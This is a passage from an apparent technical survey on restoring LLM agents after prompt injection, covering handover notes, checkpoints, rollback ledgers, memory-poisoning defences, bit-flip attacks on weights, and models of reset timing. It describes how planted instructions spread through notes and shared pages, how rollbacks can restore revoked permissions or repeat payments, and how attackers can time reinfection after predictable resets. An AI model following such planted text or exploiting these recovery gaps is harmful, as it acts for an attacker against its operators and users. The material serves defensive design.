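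The best figures cover the loss of reasons and failed attempts together. The improving agent in OptiMAS keeps a list of hypotheses across rounds. Each entry records what the agent observed, the suspected cause, the change it made, the result it expected and the evidence since then. Cheng and colleagues removed this list and measured how well the resulting teams fixed real software bugs, averaging three runs on 60 test problems. The share of bugs fixed fell from 41.7% to 22.2% for teams running GPT-5 Nano, and from 68.9% to 53.3% for teams running a Qwen model. Both results were worse than those of the single agent the process started with, which fixed 29.4% with GPT-5 Nano and 61.1% with Qwen.

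Cheng and colleagues explain that an optimiser without a record is liable to make mistakes such as repeating changes that have already failed or undoing ones that worked. In this experiment, forgetting made the agent's work harmful as well as slower. But the whole list was removed at once, so the figures don't show how much of the effect came from losing the reasons and how much from losing the record of failures. The agent's job was also to learn from experience over many rounds, so it probably needed its history more than an assistant that answers emails does.

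A failed attempt can also be worth forgetting. One island agent had recorded as fact that it couldn't place the rock. It later tried again from a greater height and succeeded, which gave it a way to reach the highest point on the island. The agent that distrusted hand-placed blocks never made such a discovery. If a note records the circumstances of a failure as well as the rule derived from it, the next session has a reason to try again when those circumstances change.

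The closest measurement for user corrections is Zhu and colleagues' figure for outdated values. The recorded history in those tests included the correction, but with GPT-4o mini the ten systems still used the old value at rates from 19% to 87%. None of the four studies measured how often agents leave a correction out of a handover note. The headings of the OptiMAS summary include changes to the task's scope but have no separate place for what the user has forbidden, so whether the summary keeps a prohibition would depend on the model that writes it.

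These studies also give no figures for lost commitments to other agents. The island agents were alone, and the OptiMAS headings don't mention promises. Unlike the other things lost in a reset, a promise remains in the other agent's conversation. That agent can remind the one that reset, but an injected instruction could also take the form of a message claiming that the recipient agreed to something it can't remember. If agent A has just reset and agent B writes, "You agreed to sign your messages 'marmalade'", A can't tell from its own context whether this is true. A shared record of commitments outside both agents would let A check, as long as neither agent could alter past entries. Agents would reread the record in each session, though, so it would have to contain fixed fields and not free text.

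### The handover note as a carrier

A handover note can preserve an infection along with the agent's work. In the recipe example, ending agent A's session removes the "marmalade" signature only if A hasn't saved it. With a handover, A has to write down what it's doing before every reset, and it may well include the signature among its working rules. The next session then reads the note before doing anything else.

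Handover notes are well suited to carrying planted instructions. A handover happens at every reset, whereas an ordinary memory file gets a new entry only when the agent decides to add one. The harness also loads the note by default, as it did the persona file that carried most infections in the virus chain. In OptiMAS, the summary covers everything the agent read during the phase, including web pages and other tool results. It returns at the start of the next phase as part of a user message, so text from a web page written by a stranger can reappear where models expect instructions from their user. A planted task fits naturally under a heading for remaining work, and a heading for exact passages may preserve its wording.

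This argument rests on the design, since Cheng and colleagues didn't test attacks. The island agents had no internet access, so nobody could send them a planted instruction. However, isolation is easy to lose. In early runs without a sandbox, some agents found other agents' runs on the same system and began interacting with them.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that condensing the notes offers some protection, because a planted instruction can get lost like any other detail. But an attacker can make the instruction more likely to survive than an ordinary fact, for instance by presenting it as a rule from the user. As models get better at writing complete notes, operators can rely less on the instruction being lost by accident.

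The two successful replacements in Shnaidman's experiment suggest a different solution, which is to have someone unaffected write the note. Shnaidman knew which claim was false and wrote texts that left it out. Cloos and colleagues could remove a false belief from an agent's files because they had already identified it. An operator facing an unknown infection doesn't know what to remove. A second model could write the note from the conversation, but it would have to read the planted text and might follow it.

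The harness could write part of the note without a model by listing the files the agent changed, the commands it ran and the tests that passed. This record can't pass on an instruction as easily, particularly if it leaves out free text such as file names the agent chose. It would preserve the state of the checkout page, but not the reason for the 30-second limit or the user's request to leave the payment code alone. The harness could copy the user's messages separately.

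A person could also check each note. A note of a few hundred words takes a minute or two to read, but 20 agents that reset every hour produce 480 notes a day. The checker would also have to notice that a harmless-looking line about signatures came from a web page and not from the user. Zha and Wang's labels would help, but if an agent handles email or browses the web, nearly every handover note would count as tainted. The next session could then load the note only by giving up its high-risk powers.

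Shortening the reset period does not resolve this. If the note carries the infection, hourly resets only split one long infection into short sessions, with another round of condensing between them. If the operator discards the notes, each reset removes whatever the agent picked up in that session, but the agent starts again with empty files, like the island agents. The operator could lose only the recent work by restarting from notes the agent wrote before it met the planted text, but would have to know which notes are old enough.

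## Restoring a saved state that is known to be clean

To restart an agent from notes that predate an infection, an operator needs copies of its state saved at intervals, called checkpoints. Returning to a checkpoint is called a rollback. Castro and Liskov's replicas could confirm for one another that a checkpoint was genuine, but agents rarely hold the same notes, so the operator needs another way to confirm this. The operator then has to work out whether the checkpoint predates the infection.

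### What agent checkpoints save

Many agent programs already take checkpoints, mainly to recover from crashes and mistakes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 of these systems and sorted them by what a rollback restores. Four examples cover the range:

| System | What a rollback restores | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation, intermediate results and pending steps | Files the agent has changed |
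| Hermes | Project files, and it removes the latest turn of the conversation | Earlier turns |
| Cline | Project files, task history or both, as the user chooses | Running programs and files outside the project |
| E2B | The sandbox's files, running programs and their memory | Everything outside the sandbox |

Suppose agent A read the "marmalade" instruction five turns ago and then saved the signature in a project file. A rollback in Hermes could restore the old file but leave the instruction in the conversation, while a rollback in LangGraph could clear the conversation but leave the signature in the file. An E2B snapshot covers both the conversation and the file, so restoring one taken after the infection would bring the infection back.

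Rolling back only part of the state can be dangerous even without an infection. Wu and colleagues describe a coding agent that removes malicious code from a project, scans the result and records that it passed. If a rollback restores the old files but keeps the record, the agent may release the malicious code as verified, even though nobody forged the record and the checkpoint system worked as designed. The researchers carried out this attack on Hermes, got a Cline agent to forward mail without authorisation, and got a LangGraph agent to pay twice.

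The double payment happens because restoring the agent doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. Developers usually advise making such requests safe to repeat, so that a bank's server recognises the second as a copy of the first. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, point out that this assumes the two requests are identical. A restored agent rewrites its request with slightly different details, so the server treats it as new. They propose keeping a record of irreversible actions outside the agent and checking it after every restoration.

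### A ledger of context states

In *ELEPHANTAGENT*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a system that records every state of an agent's context on other machines. They built it into DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running agents. The system protects the agent's tool descriptions, standing instructions, session transcript and any notes the operator has enrolled. A program called the Context Guard condenses all this into one digest, and a separate service keeps a ledger, a numbered list of digests that can only grow.

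Each user request goes through the following steps:

1. The guard calculates the digest of the stored state and asks the ledger service for its latest entry, sending a new random number with the question.
2. The service returns the latest entry with a signature that also covers the random number, which proves that the answer is fresh.
3. If the digests match, the guard gives the model exactly the state it has just checked. If they differ, it refuses the request.
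4. After the model has finished, the guard works out the next state and submits its digest. The service accepts it only if its number is one higher than the last.
5. Once it has a signed receipt, the guard stores the new state. In the tests, it also saved an encrypted snapshot every time.

The guard and the ledger service both run in trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read or change. The hardware can also sign a statement identifying the program running inside. This process is called attestation, and the guard checks the signed statement before trusting the ledger service. Attestation verifies the service's program and signing key, and the receipts verify the order and content of the states, but neither shows that the content is harmless.

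The trusted base is much larger than Castro and Liskov's small recovery monitor, because the whole program that runs the agent must be inside the protected area.

The ledger has to be on other machines because a rollback can be an attack. In one test, an organisation's notes first approved an outside company to review its code, and a later version withdrew that approval for confidential work. The attacker stopped the agent and put back the older notes. The unprotected agent sent confidential code to the outside company in all ten trials. Jin and colleagues tried five other defences. Four also failed in all ten trials, and the fifth failed in seven. Two of the five kept signatures or digests next to the notes, so the rollback restored those too, and they still matched. ElephantAgent stopped all ten attempts because the old notes did not match the latest entry in the ledger. For the same reason,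 anyone who can choose which saved copy a scheduled reset restores can bring back permissions that the operator has cancelled.

### Finding the bad step and closing the old branch

A prompt injection passes all these checks because the agent reads the text during normal work. In the recovery test, the agent read a release notice for a software package. The attacker had added a line to the notice asking the agent to include its current work item in its next request. Each session produced five ledger entries. Without protection, the planted line stayed in the agent's stored state in all ten trials.

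To recover, a user runs a command that checks each saved record against its receipt and releases the history to an auditor. Jin and colleagues used a language model, GPT-6 Astra, as the auditor and asked it whether any retrieved text contained a directive that departed from the agent's intended instructions and, if so, at which step that text first appeared. The system takes only a step number from the auditor. It finds the latest snapshot before that step, checks the snapshot against its signed digest, and makes it the first entry of a new ledger. The auditor has to read the planted text, which might mislead it into naming the wrong step, but it couldn't introduce a state that the agent had never been in.

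Suppose A reads the recipe page at step 3, writes a shopping list at step 4 and books a table at step 5. The auditor flags step 3, so A resumes from the state saved after step 2. This removes the shopping list from A's records but doesn't cancel the booking. The user can put legitimate changes back by hand.

An attacker might now copy the infected files back and resume from step 5. To prevent this, the guard ends the old ledger with the digest of a marker that no real state can produce before it opens the new one. If someone restores the infected state, the guard finds that it doesn't match the old ledger's last entry and refuses to continue. Jin and colleagues tried to resume the abandoned state after a recovery, and every attempt failed. An ordinary backup doesn't stop someone from putting the newer files back.

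All ten recoveries succeeded. The auditor named step 3 each time, and it raised no alarm in ten sessions without an injection. The recovery command took a median of 1.80 seconds, including 1.61 seconds for attestation but not the time the auditor needs to read the history. In 50 trials on five coding tasks, the protected agent completed every one and took 2% to 7% longer than the unprotected agent, or 0.6 to 1 second per trial, after the researchers removed variations in the model's response time. The extra time grows with the size of the state because the guard recalculates the whole digest for each request. Jin and colleagues suggest that hashing only the additions would avoid most of this.

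Such figures are rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, identifies 27 on this subject and finds that none reports how often recovery succeeds, how much state it loses or what it costs. Still, ten successes in ten trials are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 70%, and the test was easy in two ways. The history had only five steps, whereas an agent that wakes every 30 minutes adds at least 48 a day. The planted text was also an open directive, which the auditor had been told to look for. By contrast, the false claims that Zhang and colleagues planted in a post on a copy of Moltbook contained no directive.

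Ordinary workspace files are outside the protected state because builds and other programs constantly rewrite them. Jin and colleagues tested this gap by planting a line in a stored copy of the release notice between two requests. Every check passed, and the line entered the transcript when the agent opened the file. The auditor found it in all ten trials, and the agent went back to step 2. But the rollback doesn't change the file, so an agent that reopens it will read the same line. The operator also has to find and clean the file.

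An attacker who controls the agent's machine can also delete the snapshots. The encryption prevents undetected changes but not deletion. After a deletion, the session stops, and a user has to approve whatever local content the next session starts from.

### Weakening the bad memories and keeping the rest

Going back to step 2 discards everything the agent learned afterwards. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to suppress only the poisoned memories, without knowing when they arrived. Their method, DREAM, is for agents that retrieve stored experiences by similarity, as some of Yang and colleagues' agents did. It multiplies each memory's similarity score by a weight between 0 and 1, so an agent seldom retrieves a memory with a low weight.

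The database represents each memory as a long list of numbers. Between tasks, DREAM adds a little random noise to every list and measures how stable the memory is, for example by checking whether the noisy list is still closer to the original than to the average of all memories. Earlier work suggested that poisoned memories are less stable when noise is added. DREAM flags memories that score well below the average and reduces their weights at a rate that depends on how suspicious they are and how useful they have been. With the settings for one of the test agents, a memory with a suspicion score of 0.5 and no record of usefulness falls from a weight of 1 to 0.09 in one round. A memory that passes the test and has helped in past tasks recovers 60% of the weight it has lost, for example rising from 0.5 to 0.8.

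The researchers planted memories that took effect when a request contained a trigger phrase, and tested an agent that answers questions about hospital records and one that answers general questions. The last column gives the accuracy with the recovery rate set to zero, so that suppressed memories stay suppressed:

| Agent and model | Attack success, without and with repair | Accuracy, without and with repair | Accuracy if no memory recovers |
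|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, GPT-5.4 mini | 100%, 2% | 71%, 85% | 67% |
| General questions, GPT-5.4 mini | 60%, 0% | 26%, 61% | 38% |
| Hospital records, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63%, 4% | 46%, 75% | – |
| General questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80%, 3% | 28%, 47% | – |

Without recovery, the hospital agent was less accurate than with no defence. The noise test evidently also flags many good memories, and the method works only because most of them regain their weight. Under the published rule, a memory that passes the test but has not yet proved useful also fades, though more slowly. This poorly suits facts that an agent rarely needs but that matter a lot when it does, such as a user's instruction to leave the payment code alone.

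The results also depend heavily on tuning. In the hospital test, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with a basic decay rate of 0.6, 99% of the time at 0.7 and 0.8, and less than 1% at 0.9. The theory does not predict this pattern. The researchers could measure attack success directly, but an operator would have to find good settings without knowing which memories were poisoned. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the test could write memories that pass it, but they think this would take more access than attackers usually have. The method also has no effect on a persona file or task list that the harness loads whole.

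An operator who knows which source was bad can remove only what came from it. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, linked each fact in an agent's memory to the medical document it came from. When a hospital withdrew a document, the system deleted everything derived from it and recalculated only the affected summaries. This took between a tenth and a fifth of the tokens needed to rebuild the whole memory. But on short records, keeping a memory used at least twice as many tokens as having the agent read the current documents each time. With records of about 10,000 tokens, after 2 to 14 uses the memory had used fewer tokens than rereading everything would have, although rereading only the relevant documents still used the fewest.

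Chu tested only two small models, without an attacker, but the comparison suggests that some notes aren't worth restoring. After a reset, an agent could reread the shop's price list and its user's messages instead of trusting its own summary of them. It couldn't recover its reason for choosing a 30-second limit by rereading, because no source document contains that reason.

### When the model itself needs restoring

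*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when an attacker poisons an agent's memory, the dormant part of the attack is stored there, not in the weights. It warns that a store shared by many agents could affect them all at once. Reloading unchanged weights therefore achieves nothing, with three exceptions.

An operator may continue to train an agent's model on records of the agent's work. If those records contain a planted habit, training could move it into the weights, where it would remain even if the operator deleted all the agent's files. The operator would have to restore the weights from before that training run and remove the bad records, or the next run could teach the habit again.

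A saved model file may also have been altered. *BadEngram* (2026), a study of one such attack, includes a defence in which the publisher signs a list of digests, one for each part of the model. Before loading the model, a program recalculates the digests and rejects any part that is missing, added or changed. In a test on a complete model, the check accepted the original and identified exactly the six components that the attack had altered. It doesn't protect against a malicious version from the publisher, a compromised signing process, or changes to the weights after loading.

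Weights can change after they are loaded into memory. Reading some rows of a memory chip very rapidly can flip a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show this on a separate graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most language models. One flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.01 into about 655. In five image-recognition models, a single flip reduced accuracy by 56 to 80%. The attacker must run programs on the same processor as the victim, and the tests assumed that the operator had turned off error correction, which repairs isolated flips.

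Error correction slows these processors by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of their memory, according to *GPUBreach* (2026), so some users leave it off. It stopped the first four attacks of this kind, but *GPUThor* (2026) describes a newer attack that targets processors with it turned on. The attacks in these studies reduced model accuracy or took control of a machine, but none made an agent follow an instruction chosen by the attacker.

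Reloading does repair this kind of damage, because the copy on disk is still good. In *FATCAT* (2026), a study of physical attacks on robots, one electromagnetic pulse during start-up could make a robot behave dangerously until it shut down. A periodic restart would have ended the effect, as it does with software aging. Resetting an agent's session would not, because the model server keeps the weights loaded across sessions.

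Before reloading the weights, an operator can check whether they have changed by comparing a digest of the copy in memory with one in secure storage. This is easier than checking an agent's notes, since fixed weights have one correct value. But hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), far too long to repeat for every request. *FATCAT* therefore suggests checking at set intervals or while the machine is idle, or checking only the layers that matter most for safety. With hourly checks, damaged weights could remain in use for up to an hour.

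Some data is small enough to check at every use. Servers often store the results of processing a shared opening text, such as a system prompt, and reuse them for many requests. A flipped bit in the stored results would affect every agent that shares the prompt. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes comparing digests at each reuse and, if they differ, discarding the results and recomputing them from clean weights.

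### Dating an infection

A checkpoint is clean only if it was saved before the infection, which may happen long before the first visible symptom. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed assistants retrieving and using planted memories in later sessions, after the original malicious text was gone. In *MemPoison* (2026), planted memories still worked after 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation. The notes that Xu and colleagues planted had no effect until the user made a similar request.

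This makes the most recent checkpoint a risky choice. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, saves the agent's files and memory every few steps and returns to the latest copy when it confirms an attack. Suppose A reads the planted line at step 12, and the system saves a copy at step 15 and confirms an attack at step 18. Restoring the copy from step 15 would also restore the infection. *SafeHarness* also reduces the agent's privileges after a rollback and returns them gradually, for example after five steps without a violation, but a planted instruction could easily stay dormant for that long.

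The clean copy may also no longer exist. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default. If the agent woke every half hour and saved a checkpoint each time, those 20 would cover only ten hours. LangGraph, Cline and E2B set no default limit, so their users can go back further if they have the storage.

Even with a complete history, a late discovery means losing a lot of work. If a planted note enters memory at 10 a.m. on Monday and takes effect at 10 a.m. on Thursday, the newest clean copy is three days old. More frequent checkpoints would save at most a few hours of that work, because nearly all the loss comes from the delay in noticing. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend periodic audits so that operators have a recent clean state when they need one.

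An operator who has seen the harmful behaviour could also look for when the infection began by starting copies of the agent from old checkpoints in a sandbox and repeating the request that triggered the behaviour. If the infection persists once it arrives, a binary search would need at most seven tests to cover 72 hourly checkpoints. The agent may not react the same way every time, so each test would need several runs. The method fails if the operator can't reproduce the trigger or if the planted text depends on a web page that has since changed.

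The only checkpoint known to be clean without an investigation is the state the operator approved before the agent read anything from outside. For an agent that has worked for months, restoring it is almost the same as starting with empty files. Operators could create a more recent checkpoint by having a person review the notes and approve a new version every week, but the reviewer would still have to recognise a planted line that had not yet done anything.

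## How often agents would have to be reset

An operator with a clean state to restore must still choose how often to restore it. If resets are too rare, infected agents may infect others faster than resets can clean them, and if resets are too frequent, agents lose much of their working time to restarting. The calculations below roughly estimate these limits. Except where a source is cited, they use this reference's own simplified model, not published results, and the example values are only illustrations.

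Suppose 100 agents work together and any of them may contact any other. The transmission rate β is the number of agents that one infected agent infects per hour when all the others are healthy. If an infected agent contacts four others an hour and has a 5% chance of infecting each one, β is 0.2, or one new infection every five hours. In the virus chain experiment, the best text infected warned agents in about 5% of meetings. As before, T is the reset period. Assume for now that every reset removes the infection completely and that nobody outside the group plants new ones.

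### When an infection dies out

An infection dies out if each infected agent infects fewer than one other, on average, before its reset. The average number of agents each one infects is β multiplied by the average time an infection lasts.

Suppose the operator resets each agent at random moments that are T hours apart on average. If the resets are completely random, the expected wait for the next one is always T, however long ago the last one was. An infection therefore lasts T on average, and it dies out if

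βT < 1

With β at 0.2, T has to be below 5 hours.

Now suppose the operator resets each agent at fixed intervals, but staggers the agents so that their turns are spread evenly over the period. An infection arrives halfway through an agent's period on average, so it lasts T/2, and the condition becomes

βT/2 < 1

The limit is now 10 hours. Fixed intervals do better than random ones with the same number of resets because random intervals vary in length, and an infection is more likely to arrive during a long one.

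An outbreak can still be large when the period is just under the limit. If each infected agent infects an average of R others, and R is below 1, one infection leads on average to 1/(1 − R) infections in total, counting itself. With staggered resets, a period of 5 hours gives an R of 0.5 and an average outbreak of two agents, while a period of 9 hours gives an R of 0.9 and an average outbreak of ten.

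The 1/p estimate from the virus chain is the same condition, counted in meetings instead of hours.

### Keeping the infected share under one third

If resets are too far apart for an infection to die out, it settles at a steady level. An operator might accept this in a group that decides by voting, as long as fewer than one third of the agents are infected, which is the limit for Castro and Liskov's replicas.

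With random resets, the infected share of agents settles where new infections and resets balance. If a share i of the agents is infected, a share i of each infected agent's contacts are with agents that are already infected, so it infects only β(1 − i) others an hour. Resets clear each infected agent at a rate of 1/T an hour. The two rates are equal when i = 1 − 1/(βT), which is one third when βT is 1.5.

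With staggered resets, an agent is more likely to be infected the longer it has gone without a reset. Averaging over the whole period gives

i = 1 − (1 − e^(−x))/x, where x = βiT

When i is one third, x is about 0.874, so βT is about 2.62.

The operator could also reset all 100 agents at the same moment. This ends any infection at once, so what matters is how far it can spread before the next reset. If one agent becomes infected just after a reset, the ratio of infected to healthy agents grows by a factor of about e^(βT) over the period. An increase from 1 in 100 infected to one third raises that ratio from 1:99 to 1:2, a factor of 49.5, so βT can be at most about 3.9.

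| Aim (β = 0.2) | Random times | Staggered, fixed intervals | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection dies out | T below 5 hours | T below 10 hours | Any T |
| Infected share stays under one third | T below 7.5 hours | T below 13.1 hours | T below 19.5 hours |

The limits in the bottom row are averages, so an operator would need a margin. With random resets every 7.5 hours, the number of infected agents would typically vary by about eight on either side of 33, and would exceed the limit about half the time. Castro and Liskov's limit is also stricter, because it applies to a whole window of vulnerability rather than a single moment.

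### Resets that sometimes fail

A reset may leave the infection in place, for example because the agent's memory file survives it. Let c be the clearance probability, the chance that one reset removes the infection. An infected agent then needs 1/c resets on average. With staggered resets, the first comes after T/2 on average and each further one after another T, so the infection lasts T(1/c − 1/2), and it dies out if

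βT(1/c − 1/2) < 1

With random resets, the infection dies out if βT/c < 1. If the operator resets all the agents at once, the number infected grows by a factor of e^(βT) between resets and each reset leaves a share 1 − c of them infected, so the infection dies out if (1 − c)e^(βT) < 1.

| Chance that a reset clears the infection | Random times | Staggered | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 hours | 10 hours | Any period |
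| 90% | 4.5 hours | 8.2 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 50% | 2.5 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 25% | 75 minutes | 86 minutes | 86 minutes |
| 10% | 30 minutes | 32 minutes | 32 minutes |

The longest workable period approaches zero as c does, and when c is zero no period is short enough. The advantage of resetting all agents together also disappears quickly as c falls. When c is 50%, resetting them together allows a period only about ten minutes longer than staggering the resets does.

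The formula assumes that each reset has a fresh chance of success, which is probably too optimistic. Suppose half of all infections exist only in the conversation and half have also reached a file that resets leave alone. The first reset clears half the infected agents, so c looks like 50%. The second clears none of the rest, because the file is still there. Those agents keep infecting others, so the infection never dies out, however often agents are reset. CarryoverBench is consistent with this, since agents acted on planted instructions about as often in the fifth fresh session as in the first. An operator who wants to estimate c should therefore test the same agents after several resets rather than only the first.

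Making resets more thorough is usually more effective than making them more frequent. In the table, raising c from 50% to 90% lets an operator with staggered resets reset every 8.2 hours instead of every 3.3.

### The shortest period that capacity allows

Rebuilding agents takes time and computers, which limits how often each agent can be reset. Castro and Liskov's rule for the watchdog timer works for agents too. If the operator can rebuild 10 of the 100 agents at a time, and each takes 5 minutes, rebuilding all of them takes 10 batches, or 50 minutes. Multiplying by a safety factor of 1.5 to allow for busy times gives a minimum of 75 minutes between resets of the same agent.

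In the example, staggered resets work if the period is between 75 minutes and 10 hours. The range is wide because β is low and every reset succeeds. No period would work if c fell below about 22%, or if β rose above 1.6 with every reset still succeeding.

The second possibility is plausible. After the first hop, infected agents in the virus chain infected about half the agents they met. At four meetings an hour, that would make β about 2, and staggered resets would have to come less than an hour apart. The operator would need to rebuild at least 13 agents at a time. But the chain's conditions favoured infection. Lowering the chance of infection per meeting, as the warning in the persona file did, can widen the range much more than buying faster computers.

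Limited rebuild capacity also makes it hard to reset all the agents at once. With room for only 10 rebuilds at a time, the operator would have to stop all 100 agents together and bring them back in batches, because any still running could reinfect those already rebuilt. The average agent would then be idle for 27.5 minutes instead of 5. The operator would also have to delete or hold back unread messages, since any that infected agents sent before the stop could reinfect their recipients after the restart.

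### The cheapest period

Agents that read email or web pages can also be infected from outside the group, and then no reset period can prevent every infection. The operator can still look for the reset period with the lowest total cost.

Let C be the cost of one reset, in hours of lost work, and ε the rate at which a healthy agent picks up an infection from outside, per hour. Let h be the harm an infected agent does in an hour, compared with the value of an hour's work. Resets cost C/T per agent per hour. Outside infections arrive at a rate of ε and last T/2 on average, so they cost hεT/2. The first cost falls as T grows and the second rises, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

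T = √(2C/(hε))

Suppose a reset takes 5 minutes of work time, an hour of infection does as much harm as losing an hour of work (h = 1), and an agent picks up an infection from outside once every 100 hours (ε = 0.01). The total loss is smallest when the agent is reset about every 4.1 hours, with resets and infections each taking the equivalent of about 2% of its time. Halving or doubling that period raises the total by only a quarter, so a rough estimate is good enough, but with daily resets the loss would be about 12%.

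This formula ignores spread between agents. With spread, every outside infection leads to 1/(1 − βT/2) infections in total, and the cheapest period satisfies

1/T = √(hε/(2C)) + β/2

With β at 0.2, the required reset period falls from 4.1 hours to 2.9. If each reset also clears only half the infections, the period falls to about 83 minutes, close to the shortest that capacity allows.

Since the 1970s, computer operators have used the same square root to decide how often a long calculation should save its progress, given that a failure sends it back to the last save. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) gives the best interval as √(2 × Ts × Tf), where Ts is the time it takes to save and Tf is the average time between failures. At a computer centre Young knew, saving took 15 seconds and failures came a little less than 15 hours apart, so the best interval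 was 21 minutes.

The formulas match because both processes lose half an interval on average. Young's computer has to repeat the work from the half before a failure, while an infected agent works for the attacker during the half after the infection. Young assumed that the operator notices a failure almost immediately, whereas infections usually go unnoticed. He also remarked that failures cluster because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. Infections would probably cluster too if a planted web page stayed online.

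*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) counts only the time that a save holds up the work. In large systems, a save may take several minutes but run mostly in the background, so only the few seconds of interruption should go into the formula. An operator could similarly prepare a fresh copy of an agent while the old one finishes its task. If the interruption fell to 10 seconds, the optimal period in the first example would fall from 4.1 hours to 45 minutes. But each rebuild would still take 5 minutes of computer time, so the practical minimum would remain 75 minutes.

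The least certain part of the formula is h, because using it means assuming that harm is proportional to time. That assumption is reasonable for a planted task that runs at every scheduled wake-up, since Xu and colleagues observe that its total harm grows with how long the agent stays in service. But stealing a password takes seconds, so resets reduce that kind of harm only by preventing further infections.

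### Why predictable resets invite reinfection

The discussion so far has assumed that infections arrive at random moments, but an attacker who can choose the moment does better. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this contest as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a single resource, such as a server or a password. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, but each move carries a fixed penalty. Players find out who was in control only when they make a move. A player's score is the share of time they are in control minus their average penalty per unit of time. For an agent, infection is the attacker's move and a reset is the defender's.

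If both players move at fixed intervals from random starting points, and the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the defender's score in the symbols used above is 1 − εT/2 − C/T. The two subtracted terms are the losses from the last calculation with h = 1, so the best period is again √(2C/ε).

That holds only while the attacker keeps to the same rate. Van Dijk and colleagues also worked out the equilibrium, where neither player can improve their score by changing only their own rate. If a move takes less from the attacker's score than from the defender's, the defender's score at equilibrium is zero. Suppose each reset subtracts 5 minutes of control from the operator's score, and each attack subtracts 30 seconds from the attacker's. The attacker then strikes every 10 minutes, the operator resets every 100 minutes, and the agent is healthy 5% of the time. The resets subtract the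 same 5%, which leaves the operator with a score of zero.

An attacker who can find out when the last reset happened does even better. If the defender resets exactly every four hours, an attacker who learns one reset time knows all the others, and can control the resource almost all the time by moving immediately after each reset. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) applies this to companies that make employees change their passwords every 90 days. An attacker can detect a change by trying the old password, then steal the new one straight away. Against such an attacker, the fixed schedule costs money and gives the company no control.

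One option is to reset agents so often that attacks become unprofitable. An attacker who strikes right after each reset gains at most one full interval of control, so the attack loses money if that control is worth less than the attack costs. Bowers and colleagues give the example of a company with 10,000 keys that protect its documents. Stealing them all costs $10,000, and each stolen key is worth about $4 a year to the thief, or $40,000 a year in total. If the company replaces the keys more often than every three months, a rational thief gives up.

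Resetting often enough to make attacks unprofitable is much harder with agents because attacking them is so cheap. If an infected agent were worth a dollar an hour to the attacker, and a one-cent message could reinfect it, the operator would have to reset the agent more often than every 36 seconds. In the example, restarting the agent takes longer than that. The operator could instead try to make attacks more expensive, for instance by accepting messages only from verified senders.

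The other way out is to make resets unpredictable. If the time to the next reset is completely random, the attacker can't predict it from when the last one happened. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker then does best either to strike at regular intervals or, if resets are frequent enough, not to attack at all. In their simulations, a mixed schedule, in which the defender waits a fixed time after each reset and then a random time, worked better. When each attack took twice as much off the attacker's score as each reset took off the defender's, the defender scored 0.50 with the best completely random schedule and 0.72 with the best mixed one. Both schedules kept the attacker away, but the mixed one needed only a little over half as many resets. The researchers don't know whether another schedule would do better.

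Van Dijk and colleagues show that fixed intervals with a random starting point beat random intervals against an attacker who gets no information during the game. This agrees with the twofold advantage of fixed intervals in the spread calculation. A mixed schedule keeps most of that advantage. Suppose each agent waits six hours after a reset and then a random time that averages three hours. An infection that arrives at a random moment lasts five hours on average, so with β at 0.2, the longest average period that contains the spread is nine hours, compared with 10 for fixed intervals and 5 for completely random ones.

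Bowers and colleagues also advise defenders to hide the times of their moves, for example by not recording when they cleaned a system. This is difficult with agents. OpenClaw's public documentation gives its default reset time, 4 a.m., and even if the operator picks a secret time, an agent's behaviour may reveal it. If agent A stops signing its messages "marmalade", an infected neighbour can see that something has changed and repeat the request, without having to look for the time of the last reset as an outside attacker would.

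### One message to every agent

FlipIt describes a contest over a single resource. Laszka, Horvath and colleagues (2014) point out in *FlipThem* that real systems usually consist of several resources that an attacker can target. When those resources are agents, one move can reach all of them, such as a post in a channel they all read or a change to a web page they all consult.

The spread formulas don't apply when many agents read the same infectious message, because the infection doesn't have to pass from agent to agent. If 100 agents read a message that has a 5% chance of infecting each one, about five are infected straight away. If the chance is 55%, about 55 are infected, well over one third. This happens whether the operator resets the agents every hour or every week. Resetting more often only cleans them sooner. Castro and Liskov's replicas have the same weakness when they share a flaw.

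Resets help less if the message stays on a page that the agents share. Suppose each agent reads the page about once an hour, at random times, and reading it always infects the agent. If each agent is reset every 75 minutes on a staggered schedule, the fastest in the example, about 43% of the agents are infected at any moment, even if they never infect one another.

An operator could slow the infection from such a broadcast by staggering when agents read it. If only ten agents could open a new outside message during each reset period, at most ten would catch the infection directly from it in that period, and resets could clear them before the next ten read it. It would take ten periods for all 100 agents to see the message, which might be acceptable for a newsletter but not for an urgent request. The method also fails if the first ten pass the instruction on or save it in a shared file.

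### What the 2026 experiments measure

The formulas need five numbers besides the period, and the experiments supply only parts of them.

| Quantity | What the experiments measure | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β | The chance of infection per meeting, which Papadopoulos and colleagues put at 55% or 17% after the first hop, depending on the file | How many other agents a working agent meets in an hour |
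| Clearance probability c | Close to zero if a reset clears only the conversation, according to Xu and colleagues | The chance that restoring the files as well removes an infection |
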